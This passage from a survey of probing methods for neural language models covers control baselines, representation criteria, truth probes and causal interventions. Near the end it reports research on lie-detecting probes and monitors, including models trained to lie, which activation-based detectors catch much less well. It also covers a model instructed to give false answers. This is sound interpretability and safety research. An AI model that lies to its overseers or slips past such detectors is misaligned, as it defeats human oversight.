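which is small when the probe gives the correct labels high probabilities. But Bob doesn't start with a trained probe, so the message has to cover the cost of that as well. Voita and Titov calculate the cost in two ways. With a variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, using less precision for weights that matter less, and then the labels. With an online code, she sends a small batch of labels, both of them train a probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next, larger batch. They repeat this until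 Bob has everything. A simple pattern makes for a short message under either code, because a small probe can express it and a few examples reveal it.

On ELMo's embedding layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on Hewitt and Liang's random labels (96.3%) than on the real parts of speech (93.7%). But the description length, measured with the online code, was 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones. On the first recurrent layer, it was 96 kilobits for the real labels and 515 for the random ones. The variational method also removes unneeded units from the probe. On the first recurrent layer, it kept 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real labels, and 272 and 260 for the random ones. Accuracy depended on the probe's design and was higher for the random labels in eight of ten designs on the embedding layer, whereas description length was shorter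 for the real labels in all ten.

A short description shows that a strong regularity connects the activations to the labels, but not what that regularity is. Ease of learning also depends on more than the information in the activations. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, placed a second copy of each ELMo word embedding next to the first, which adds no information. With up to 2,048 training examples, a probe for grammatical relations did better on these doubled embeddings than on the first recurrent layer, which had beaten the single embeddings throughout. With all the training data, doubling made almost no difference. Since an online code is shorter when the probe learns faster, the number of dimensions might affect its length too.

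### Networks without training

The random versions of BERT in the dead salmon test showed how well a probe can do on layers that have learned nothing. Hewitt and Liang ran a similar comparison, passing ELMo's trained word embeddings through recurrent layers with random weights. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on the random layers and 96.6% on ELMo's trained second layer. A multilayer probe did marginally better on the random layers (97.1% against 97.0%). The linear probe's selectivity differed more, at 20.6 on the random layers and 31.4 on the trained second layer. Random layers mix in some of each word's context while leaving the word itself easy to identify.

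Voita and Titov compared trained and random layers on seven tasks. For parts of speech, in a larger dataset than before, the online code took 462 kilobits with the embeddings alone, 294 after a random layer and 192 after the trained first layer. Mixing in context at random therefore achieved 168 of the 270 kilobits saved by the trained layer. Training did not always shorten the code. For coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing), the variational code was slightly longer for the trained second layer (56.8 kilobits) than for the random one (54.3), although the online code was shorter for the trained layer.

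If a probe predicts a property better from a trained network than from versions of it with random weights, training has made the property easier to extract, possibly as a side effect. Belinkov describes an experiment in which he, Ravichander and Hovy trained networks on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property from the networks' activations.

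### Neighbouring words

Researchers often assume that a probe given the activation at a single word cannot work out the grammar of the sentence for itself. Kunz and Kuhlmann tested how much a single activation in BERT reveals about nearby words. They trained a small probe to identify the next word from a vocabulary of 8,282, and in layer 3 it was right 62.3% of the time. Accuracy for the previous word peaked at 51.2%, in layer 2. It peaked at 24.2% for words two places away and 14.7% for words three places away. On the embedding layer, the probe identified neighbouring words correctly only 6% to 12% of the time.

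A part-of-speech probe could use neighbouring words to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis: the probe uses only the identity of the neighbouring words. They argue that researchers who claim to have found linguistic structure should be able to rule this out, and that the usual baselines do not. Random labels test memorisation, and word embeddings contain no context. A random network does mix in context, but a trained one may just preserve it better.

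Restricting the probe does not settle whether it reads information stored in the representation or learns the task from neighbouring words, because nobody has proved that a given probe is too weak to do the latter. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that, with no more than 1,024 training examples, a probe for the type of grammatical relation did better on BERT's embedding layer than on layer 6, apparently because it could quickly learn easy cases such as "the" attaching to a noun. If the middle layers stored grammatical relations in a convenient form, one might expect them to have the greatest advantage when training data were scarce.

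Probes do best on lower layers for parts of speech and on middle layers for relations between words. Some researchers have taken this well-known pattern as a sign that networks process language in stages, as older software did. The hypothesis offers another explanation, because the lower layers are also the best source for immediate neighbours, and the middle layers for words further away. Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that probe accuracy leaves open, but does not prove, the possibility that probes use only neighbouring words. They also argue that a restricted probe measures how easy the task is to learn from the activations.

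### Task format

Probes for more abstract properties in larger models can rely on different shortcuts. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) probed Qwen3-14B, an open language model, for the type of reasoning a problem requires. It used 250 deductive problems, 250 inductive problems and 250 abductive problems (choosing the best explanation of some observations), with each type taken from a different benchmark. At layer 32 of 40, a linear probe identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy.

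Each type came from a single benchmark, however, so a probe could separate the types by recognising the benchmark. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary and style, and the abductive one has two answer options instead of four. Sahoo and colleagues used a regression to predict each activation from its benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, where chance is 33.3%, and they conclude that format accounts for the entire separation.

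The accuracy was almost certain to fall to chance in this test. Subtracting whatever the benchmark predicts gives the three groups practically the same average activation, and a logistic regression cannot separate groups with equal averages. The subtraction would also have removed any variable Qwen had for the type of reasoning, so the original 100% accuracy could reflect a representation of reasoning type, of format or of both.

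Sahoo and colleagues also tried steering the model from one type of reasoning towards another, but the effect was not significantly greater than that of adding random directions of the same size (p = 0.286). This is slight evidence against a reasoning variable, though the test was weak because it used only 20 random directions. A more informative dataset would present every type of reasoning in several formats, so that a researcher could train the probe on some formats and test it on the others.

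A control can separate a property from a shortcut that a probe might use, provided the two vary independently. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an activation taken from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work as a patch. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control shuffles the success labels among activations at the same position, which keeps the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between activations and success. All 50 probes at the layers examined did better than this control. Their average advantage in AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 with Qwen 2.5 7B. The probes were therefore detecting something besides position, though it could be another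 correlate of success.

### When a probe fails

A logistic regression on the two units a and b cannot predict the answer, although their activations determine it completely. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that a highly nonlinear encoding may contain a great deal of information even if a given family of predictors can use little of it. A larger probe may not solve the problem, since it may need more examples than the researcher has. In Pimentel and colleagues' Basque experiment, even the best of 50 multilayer probes extracted less information from BERT than from fastText. The information may also be at a layer or word other than the one probed.

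A failed probe shows only that this kind of probe, trained on this much data, did not find the property in these activations. To make a stronger case that the property is absent, a researcher could deliberately add it to the activations, in forms that the network might use, and check that the probe finds it. Even then, the result would cover only the forms tested.

### What the weights of a probe mean

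When a linear probe succeeds, it is tempting to look at its weights to see which units carry the property. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show why this can go wrong. They were concerned with brain recordings, but the arithmetic is the same for two units in a network. Suppose that

h₁ = signal + noise
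h₂ = noise

with the same noise in both. The best way to read the signal is to compute h₁ − h₂, which cancels the noise exactly. The probe's weights are then 1 and −1, equal in size, although h₂ contains no signal at all. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) calls a variable like h₂ a suppressor.

The second unit still helps the probe. If the signal has variance 1 and the noise, independent of it, has variance 4, h₁ alone accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the signal, while both units together account for all of it. But a unit's weight doesn't measure how much signal the unit carries. In another example, from Haufe and colleagues, two groups differ on average only in the first channel, yet the best linear classifier gives twice as much weight to the second channel.

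For a single readout, their correction is to multiply the weights w by the covariance matrix Σ of the activations, which records how the units vary together:

pattern ∝ Σw

In the example with variances 1 and 4, the covariance matrix has rows (5, 4) and (4, 4). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0), so the pattern correctly assigns the signal to h₁ alone. The distinction matters when researchers use a probe to find a feature's direction, because the weights point along (1, −1) but a change in the signal moves the activations along (1, 0).

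The probe's weights and the corrected pattern agree if the units are uncorrelated and have equal variances, which is rarely the case. The correction also doesn't test whether the probe has learned the intended property. If a probe for reasoning type has instead learned to recognise a benchmark, the corrected pattern will show which units vary with the benchmark.

### The claim that a controlled probe supports

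Belinkov concludes that probes are better suited to relative claims about how easily a property can be extracted than to absolute claims about the quality of a representation. Usable information gives a way to write such a claim down. Let c stand for the rival sources of the probe's success that the researcher has measured, such as the word itself, its neighbours, its position and the format of the text. The claim is that

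H_V(y | c) − H_V(y | h, c) > 0

This means that, on inputs of the kind tested, probes in the family V predict the property y better from c and the activations h together than from c alone. If c is the whole input and V contains every function, the difference in prediction quality is zero for any network, as Pimentel and colleagues' argument implies. If V is limited, the difference can be positive, which means that these probes can get information from the activations that they could not extract from c themselves. To attribute this to training, the researcher also has to show that the difference is larger than in networks with random weights.

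A researcher might find that linear probes trained on 1,500 sentences predict the past tense better from layer 10 than from the verb and its neighbours, and by a wider margin than in random networks. This would still be true of a network with one unit for each of the twelve combinations of tense and aspect. It would also be true of a network that tracked something closely associated with the past tense, such as whether the text is a story, as long as the verb and its neighbours did not carry that information. The finding would show that tense is decodable under those conditions, but not that any state of the network stands for it.

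## Represented content

Mutual information is symmetric, so if a network's activations carry information about tense, tense carries exactly as much information about the activations. Representation is not symmetric. A map of Toronto represents the city, but the city does not represent the map. The map can also be inaccurate, and people can use it to find their way around.

Many things carry information without representing anything in this sense. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of the idea of representation across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, gives the examples of heart rate, which carries information about excitement, and green leaves, which carry information about past sunlight. Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation of the input. This is harmless for some purposes, but it doesn't allow for a representation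 to be mistaken. For example, people sometimes see faces in electrical sockets. Suppose a region of the brain responds to a socket exactly as it does to a face. Going by correlation alone, the region reliably indicates "a face or something like one", so its response to the socket is correct. The response is a mistake only if the region's job is to detect faces.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these ideas into tests for language models. A network's activations represent a property Z, on Harding's proposal, if they meet three criteria:

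1. Information: the activations carry information about Z.
2. Use: the network uses this information to perform its task.
3. Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to be wrong about Z.

The test for information is a probe that predicts Z well on new inputs. Use is harder to test because nobody knows how the later layers read Z, if they do. Harding's solution is to train many successful probes of a kind that the later layers might plausibly resemble, such as small linear ones, and to treat them as stand-ins. The researcher then looks for an intervention a on the activation h that makes every one of these probes g less certain about Z,

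H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged. If the network's output then gets worse in the way one would expect, the network was using the information.

Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. An intervention that removes information about whether the subject is singular should bring the two closer to 50% each. If the model instead chose "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its output might be worse, but it would still be distinguishing singular from plural, so the intervention would have damaged something else.

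To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activation instead of removing information from it. Suppose BERT has been trained to classify sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and it wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the activation so that the probes classify the word as a noun, again leaving other properties unchanged. If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

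No experiment can meet these conditions perfectly, since nobody can train a probe for every other property. Harding suggests controlling for the properties that appear in rival explanations, keeping the changes small, and comparing them with random changes of the same size. Iterative null-space projection, a popular method, falls short of this standard. It trains a linear probe, deletes the directions the probe uses, and repeats until no linear probe succeeds. But the directions for one property may overlap with those for another, so the deletion can remove both.

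A state can easily pass the first test and fail the second. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and all their information comes from the uncle, but they are not his beliefs, since he buys shares based on his own predictions. A probe is like the forecaster, because its training rewards accurate answers regardless of what the network does with the same activations.

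The third criterion is more controversial. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) keeps versions of the first two but drops this one. A driver who stays on the highways will do just as well with a map that gets every side street wrong, and someone who confuses north and south will get lost even with a perfect map. So a representation's accuracy alone does not explain success or failure. This is a good reason not to treat every wrong output as a sign of misrepresentation. But the driver's map does misrepresent the side streets, and Harding requires only that such errors be possible.

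### Usable and used information

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they train classifiers on brain recordings. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2019) reject what they call the decoder's dictum, the principle that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. A classifier can exploit any regularity in the recordings, including one that the rest of the brain does not use. Ritchie and colleagues suggest that decoding is better evidence when its results also predict behaviour.

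Baker and colleagues divide the question into four parts: whether a state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. The signals leaving the retina contain useful information about which object a person is looking at, but not in a form that a simple decoder can read. A rat in a maze might have easily readable information about the texture of the walls that doesn't help it find food.

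A system can also carry information that would help with a task, and that it could use, without using it. When someone judges the overall direction of a field of moving dots, many parts of the nervous system carry information about the directions of single dots and small clusters, but perhaps only some of these parts affect the judgement. Neuroscientists know that area MT affects it, because intervening on MT changes a monkey's decisions.

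Baker and colleagues do not rank these notions. An engineer who wants to adapt a trained network to a new task needs information in a usable format, whether or not the original network used it. But a researcher who wants to explain why a network gave a certain answer needs to know which information the network used.

Knowing what a state responds to and what it controls may not be enough to tell what it represents. Neuroscientists have known for decades that part of a frog's brain responds to moving dark spots and controls how the frog catches prey, but they still disagree about what the activity there represents.

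### Truth probes and negated sentences

These problems are most serious when researchers look for a state that stands for truth. If a language model had such a state, a monitor could compare it with the model's output and detect lies. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, using 6,084 statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. The probes did fairly well on subjects absent from their training data.

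Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30B, a 60-layer model from Meta, and added 10,000 statements about capital cities. Accuracy on new subjects ranged from 69% to 97%. They then tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." About half of these were true, so guessing would give roughly 50% accuracy.

| Test statements | Negations in the training data | Last layer | Fourth from last | Eighth from last |
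|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | None | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | None | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts | Companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | None | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | None | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| Negated companies | Facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

When the training data contained no negations, five of the six results on negated statements were worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by "not" would give a statement and its negation the same answer, and would score about 18% on negated facts. The probes scored 37% to 41%, which suggests that they responded to negation, but not enough. Training on negated statements about the other subject, as well as on the original version of every test statement, raised the scores only to between 53% and 63%.

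Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original probes had probably found a property that correlates with truth in the training data, rather than truth itself. They list candidates such as "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed", "true or asserted in textbooks" and "accepted by the scientific community". More varied data could rule out some of these. But researchers can train probes only on statements they can label with confidence, and they want to use the probes on statements they can't. Any property that matches truth on the statements they can label will do equally well in training. If some labels are wrong, a property such as "commonly believed" could do even better than truth.

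Burns and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, gives a probe pairs of statements in which one is the negation of the other, and trains it to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are its outputs for the two statements. The first term pushes the outputs to add up to 1, and the second pushes one of them towards 0. Burns and colleagues reported accuracies that were often above 80%. When Levinstein and Herrmann applied the method to LLaMA, the probes satisfied both conditions almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In the last layer, the average output was 0.97 for statements without a negation and 0.04 for statements with one. The probe had mostly learned to detect negation, even though the researchers had normalised the two groups of activations separately to prevent this.

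Better normalisation might solve that problem, but consistency alone cannot single out truth. If most people believe exactly one statement in each pair, a probe for "most people believe this" would satisfy both conditions just as well as a probe for truth.

### A second direction for truth

The failure on negated statements does not show that a model has no consistent state for truth. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and suppose that two units in a network have these values:

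affirmative statements: (t, 2t)
negated statements: (t, −2t)

A probe trained on affirmative statements might add the two units, which gives 3t. For negated statements the sum is −t, so the probe misclassifies all of them, even though the first unit separates true from false in both cases.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) reports a similar structure in several open language models. In a two-dimensional subspace, one direction separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, while the other separates them with the opposite sign when they are negated. Training a probe only on affirmative statements does not determine which direction it uses. Levinstein and Herrmann added some negated statements, but the 550 about companies made up only about 3% of the training data in that experiment, which may have been too few.

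This is a good reply to the claim that the failure on negations counts against a truth representation, but it is less effective against the rest of the list. If people commonly believe a statement, they usually don't believe its negation, so a direction for "commonly believed" could handle negation equally well. Researchers have also begun to test whether networks use these representations. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Marks and Tegmark (2024) responded to the criticism by building new datasets and by intervening on the states they had found to check that these affected the model's outputs appropriately.

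Some statements are also neither simply true nor simply false, such as Levinstein and Herrmann's example "France is hexagonal". *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) argues that existing truth probes depend on several flawed assumptions, and proposes a probe with more than two classes.

Results on lying are less encouraging. Testing a lie detector requires a model that demonstrably believes the opposite of what it writes. *Did you lie?*, a study of four detectors, concludes that most existing models trained for this purpose do not meet that requirement, and introduces 13 newly trained models whose written reasoning contains evidence of the contrary belief. The detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie, but every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse when the lying came from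 training. This may be because detectors partly respond to the instruction to lie, which is present only in the prompted case.

### Are mistaken probes a special problem?

Yetman considers Levinstein and Herrmann's concern that a probe may detect only a correlate of truth legitimate, but points out that any network can learn a shortcut of this kind. BERT, for instance, learned to judge that one sentence follows from another if the second contains all the words of the first. Yetman argues that probes are still useful. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if only indirectly, and the failure of every probe is strong evidence that they carry information about neither truth nor its correlates. Similarly, cells in the visual cortex respond directly to patterns of light on the retina, but the brain still processes their activity as information about objects.

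This defence supports the claim that truth is decodable. But Levinstein and Herrmann were asking whether the probes had found a representation of truth, and indirect information isn't enough to establish that. The visual cortex is a helpful comparison because later parts of the brain use its activity to deal with objects. Without similar evidence about a language model, a researcher cannot say whether the model uses the state as a sign of truth or of something else. Yetman also requires interventions to show what role a state plays, so the disagreement is mostly about how much a successful probe shows before any intervention.

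The difference between truth and its correlates matters in practice for a lie detector. A probe that detects whether a statement is commonly believed would do well on geography but fail on a popular myth, or on a new scientific result that only the model has worked out.

### Standards for belief

A state could represent truth in some narrow task without being anything like a belief. In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling a state a belief, which Yetman summarises as accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. The state should generally be right about matters on which the model has enough information. Its values for logically related statements should fit together, so that it does not mark both a statement and its negation as true. It should represent truth in the same way across different subjects. Finally, the model should use the state to determine what it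 writes, as a person would use a belief.

The LLaMA experiments show why accuracy and coherence are separate standards. Probes trained on labels were accurate on affirmative statements but incoherent on negations, while those trained without labels were almost perfectly coherent but hardly better than chance. As Williams and colleagues explain, Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four standards as matters of degree, so that it is more useful to think of a state as a belief the better it meets them. This avoids an arbitrary cut-off, but researchers who want to call an output a lie must still decide how belief-like the state has to be.

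The use standard also separates beliefs from other states with the same subject matter. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that a list of the concepts active in a model is not enough to show which proposition, or claim a sentence can express, the model represents. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Negated statements cause the same difficulty, since "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" involve almost the same concepts.

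Knowing which proposition a model represents does not show what attitude the model takes toward it. The model might believe that a war has begun, have starting a war as its goal, or suppose that there is a war in order to reason about the consequences. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes. Chalmers proposes, as a long-term aim, a "thought logging" system that would record a model's most relevant attitudes over time.

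Current methods can only partly identify the content a model represents. Ordinary probing needs a separate classifier for each proposition. Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress by combining a probe for names, a probe for countries and a third that detects which name belongs with which country. Together, the probes can produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". But Chalmers points out that training a probe requires knowing the right answer. Researchers can usually check whether Greg lives in Italy according to the text, but they have no comparable way to label a model's goals.

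### Choosing between possible contents

Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state, from its content, which is what the state stands for. An experiment can identify the vehicle without establishing the content. Suppose that the activation along a direction in a language model is high for "Paris is in France" and low for "Paris is in Spain", and that changing it changes the model's answers. The direction might stand for "true", for "commonly asserted" or for "the model will answer yes". Only unusual questions can distinguish these possibilities. The table assumes a model that is good at arithmetic and has learned that the claim about brains is a myth.

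| Input | True | Commonly asserted | Model will answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in France" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "17 × 23 = 391" | Yes | No | Yes |
| "People use only 10% of their brains" | No | Yes | No |
| "Paris is in France", after an instruction to answer every question wrongly | Yes | Yes | No |

A state that represents truth should be high, low and high on the last three inputs. One that represents "commonly asserted" should be low, high and high, and one that represents the answer the model is about to give should be high, low and low. The researcher has to check the model's actual answers, because a model that represents the myth as true would answer "yes" to the third question.

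If a model has learned something false, a state that stands for truth should be high for the false statement, which would be a misrepresentation. A state that stands for the coming answer would also be high, but it would be correct. To tell the two apart, a researcher could instruct the model to answer wrongly and then ask about the same falsehood. The state that stands for truth should stay high, while the one that stands for the coming answer should fall.

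These inputs would not rule out every rival. For instance, "true" and "accepted by scientists" agree on all four rows if scientists accept the multiplication. A researcher can add a case to rule out each rival that someone thinks of, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that anyone can rule out all of them using only statements with reliable labels.

Evidence about how later layers use the state can narrow the choice further. A state for "commonly asserted" should help the model predict what a stranger will write on a forum, while a state for truth should matter more when the model has to plan an experiment. Chalmers notes that many philosophers now combine evidence from correlations with the input and evidence from use, because the correlations provide little evidence about abstract concepts and use is often consistent with several contents. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein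 (2024) describe another family of theories, in which content also depends on the process that selected the state, such as evolution or training. On such a theory, a state would represent truth if training had favoured it because it tracked truth.

Training may not have favoured one content over another, however. If two properties nearly always occurred together in the training data, a network could do equally well by treating them as one. Harding accepts that if researchers cannot change the information about one property without also changing that about the other, there may be no fact about which of them the network represents.

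## Information the network uses

Probes can't show whether a network uses information, since they only read the activations. To find out, researchers change that information and see whether the output changes. This is difficult because an intervention may also change other information, or may affect the output through a route the network doesn't otherwise use.

### Idle information

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) ran the experiment mentioned earlier, in which probes could read a property that was useless in training. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some on ordinary pairs of sentences and others only on about 70,000 pairs in which every main verb was in the past tense, so that tense could not help the networks choose an answer. They then tested whether probes could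 tell past from present tense on a separate set of sentences.

For one type of recurrent network, the probe's accuracy was 82.9% after ordinary training on the same amount of data and 82.8% after past-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for other networks, and for probes that tested whether the subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. When the word vectors started out random, accuracy on tense fell to between 61% and 64%, but it was still about the same after either kind of training. In a simpler experiment, Ravichander and colleagues had a network judge whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, which may have less room for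 irrelevant information.

These results do not quite show that the networks did not use tense, because nobody changed the tense and checked the output. Training only on past-tense sentences does not require a network to learn to treat present-tense ones the same way.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went a step further and removed the information. They took the last layer of BERT, from which the model predicts words, and applied iterative null-space projection, which repeatedly trains a probe and deletes its directions. If a probe has weights W, each round replaces the activation h with Ph, where P is a projection chosen so that

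WP = 0

The probe then gets nothing from the activation. If BERT was using the property, its word predictions should get worse.

Deleting any large part of an activation can make a network's predictions worse, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because the words were visible in the input.

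| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions deleted | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
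| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could detect where phrases start and end far more accurately than guessing, which is right about 59% of the time, but removing this information did not harm the network's performance. Removing part-of-speech information did much more harm than removing information at random. Across the six properties tested, the correlation between probe accuracy and the property's importance was only 0.09, although six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

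The result for grammatical relations is less clear, because the deletion removed 738 of the 768 dimensions and random deletion was almost as harmful. Elazar and colleagues also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output layer. This restored performance completely for the 12 parts of speech, but accuracy returned only to 74% for grammatical relations, so that deletion must have removed other information as well.

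Whether a network uses a piece of information also depends on the task. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, and when Elazar and colleagues hid the words, removing information about phrase boundaries hurt its predictions slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Even if removing information at the last layer has no effect, earlier layers may have already used it, or some of it may remain in a form that linear probes cannot detect.

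### Completeness and selectivity

The trouble with grammatical relations illustrates a general problem. An intervention should change all of the information about one property and none of the information about others. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, call these two requirements completeness and selectivity, and score both from 0 to 1 using separate probes. Completeness measures how close the probe's output for the target property comes to what the researcher intended. For another property, selectivity is

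S = 1 − d(p_after, p_before) / m

where p_before and p_after are the probabilities that a probe gives to the values of that property, d is the distance between them, and m is the largest distance possible.

Suppose a researcher wants to change a subject from singular to plural without affecting tense. The intervention changes the number completely, so completeness is 1. But it also lowers the probability of the past tense from 0.9 to 0.6. The shift is 0.3 and the largest possible shift is 0.9, so selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the scores in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

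R = 2CS / (C + S)

Here it is 0.8. An intervention that did nothing would be perfectly selective, but its completeness and reliability would be 0.

Completeness and selectivity tend to trade off when the directions for two properties overlap, but better methods can reduce the trade-off. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares four methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the much smaller Pythia-70M. Its own method, HDMI, had perfect completeness and usually the highest reliability, though an older method was more selective on one set of sentences about reflexive pronouns.

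Probes produce these scores, so high reliability means that the information probes can detect has changed as intended. The network may still extract the property in some other way.

### The features a probe reads

A probe's direction can affect a model's output even when the features most closely aligned with it are not the most important ones. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google. They told the model to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", when judging factual statements. Their probe was the general truth direction proposed by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, which separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in layer 20 (AUROC 0.98).

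They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to divide the activations in that layer into 16,384 features, and ranked the features in two ways. One ranking measured how closely a feature's direction d matched the probe's weights w, using |w · d|. The other measured how sensitive the model's answer was to the feature, using the average size of the gradient

∂(score for "True" − score for "False") / ∂f

where f is the feature's activation. This gradient is the rate at which the answer would shift if the feature became slightly more active.

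Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though that is about 20 times as many as expected by chance. When Tiwari and colleagues ablated 16 shared features, 13% of the answers flipped, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random features flipped 1%. However, ablating the probe-only features shifted the probe's output by 24%, compared with 5% for the shared features.

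Random features are a weak baseline because most SAE features are inactive on any given input, so ablating a random set removes almost nothing. The comparison with probe-only features is more informative. That difference was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the data and tested them on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%).

Further comparisons, all with 16 features, help to explain the result:

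| Ablated | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| Features that contribute most to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| Shared features | 12.1% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random features | 0.8% |

The second set takes account of how active each feature is as well as its direction, and ablating it flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. So the probe contained useful information about which features mattered, but its weights alone did not identify them well. Gradients alone did no better, since the model may be very sensitive to a feature that is rarely active, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing.

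Flipping answers also does not necessarily make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 of the 90 flips were from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The shared features seem to push the model towards answering "True". Tiwari and colleagues mainly studied one model, one layer and one task, and do not claim to have found a general mechanism for deception.

### Two networks with the same data

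More observations would not solve the problem of predicting what an intervention does. Suppose that two networks each have internal units h₁ and h₂, and that their outputs are

F = h₁
F′ = h₁ + 5h₂

If h₂ is 0 on every natural input, F and F′ give the same output on all of those inputs, and any probe, correlation or comparison of averages gives the same result for both. But raising h₂ by 1 has no effect on F and raises F′ by 5. The 5 could be any number, including a negative one, so data from natural inputs do not determine even the sign of the effect.

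Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general result of this kind. Their estimand is the first-order effect of an intervention, averaged over inputs:

α = E[Δ(h) · ∇F(h)]

Here Δ(h) is the change made to the activation and ∇F(h) is the gradient of the output. If the average change points even partly in a direction in which natural activations never vary, any value of α is consistent with the observed data. The proof assumes that the possible networks include those made by adding a linear function to F, such as F′ = F + 5h₂.

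Two units that both vary can cause the same difficulty. Suppose h₁ and h₂ are equal on every input, and the output is h₂. A linear probe on h₁ predicts the output perfectly, and its slope suggests that raising h₁ by 1 would raise the output by 1, but raising h₁ alone would not change the output.

Researchers with access to the network's weights can avoid this limit by calculating the gradient from them. Guo and colleagues tested how much this helps in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, on tasks such as recalling capital cities and doing arithmetic. They ablated single SAE features and counted only the ablations that had an effect. The gradient correctly predicted whether the right answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of these cases, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 35% for linear probes.

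The probes scored low partly because they were applied only to the last position in the prompt. Many features were active only at earlier positions, so the probes predicted that ablating them would change nothing, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as an error. The low scores therefore don't show that probes usually predict the wrong direction of change.

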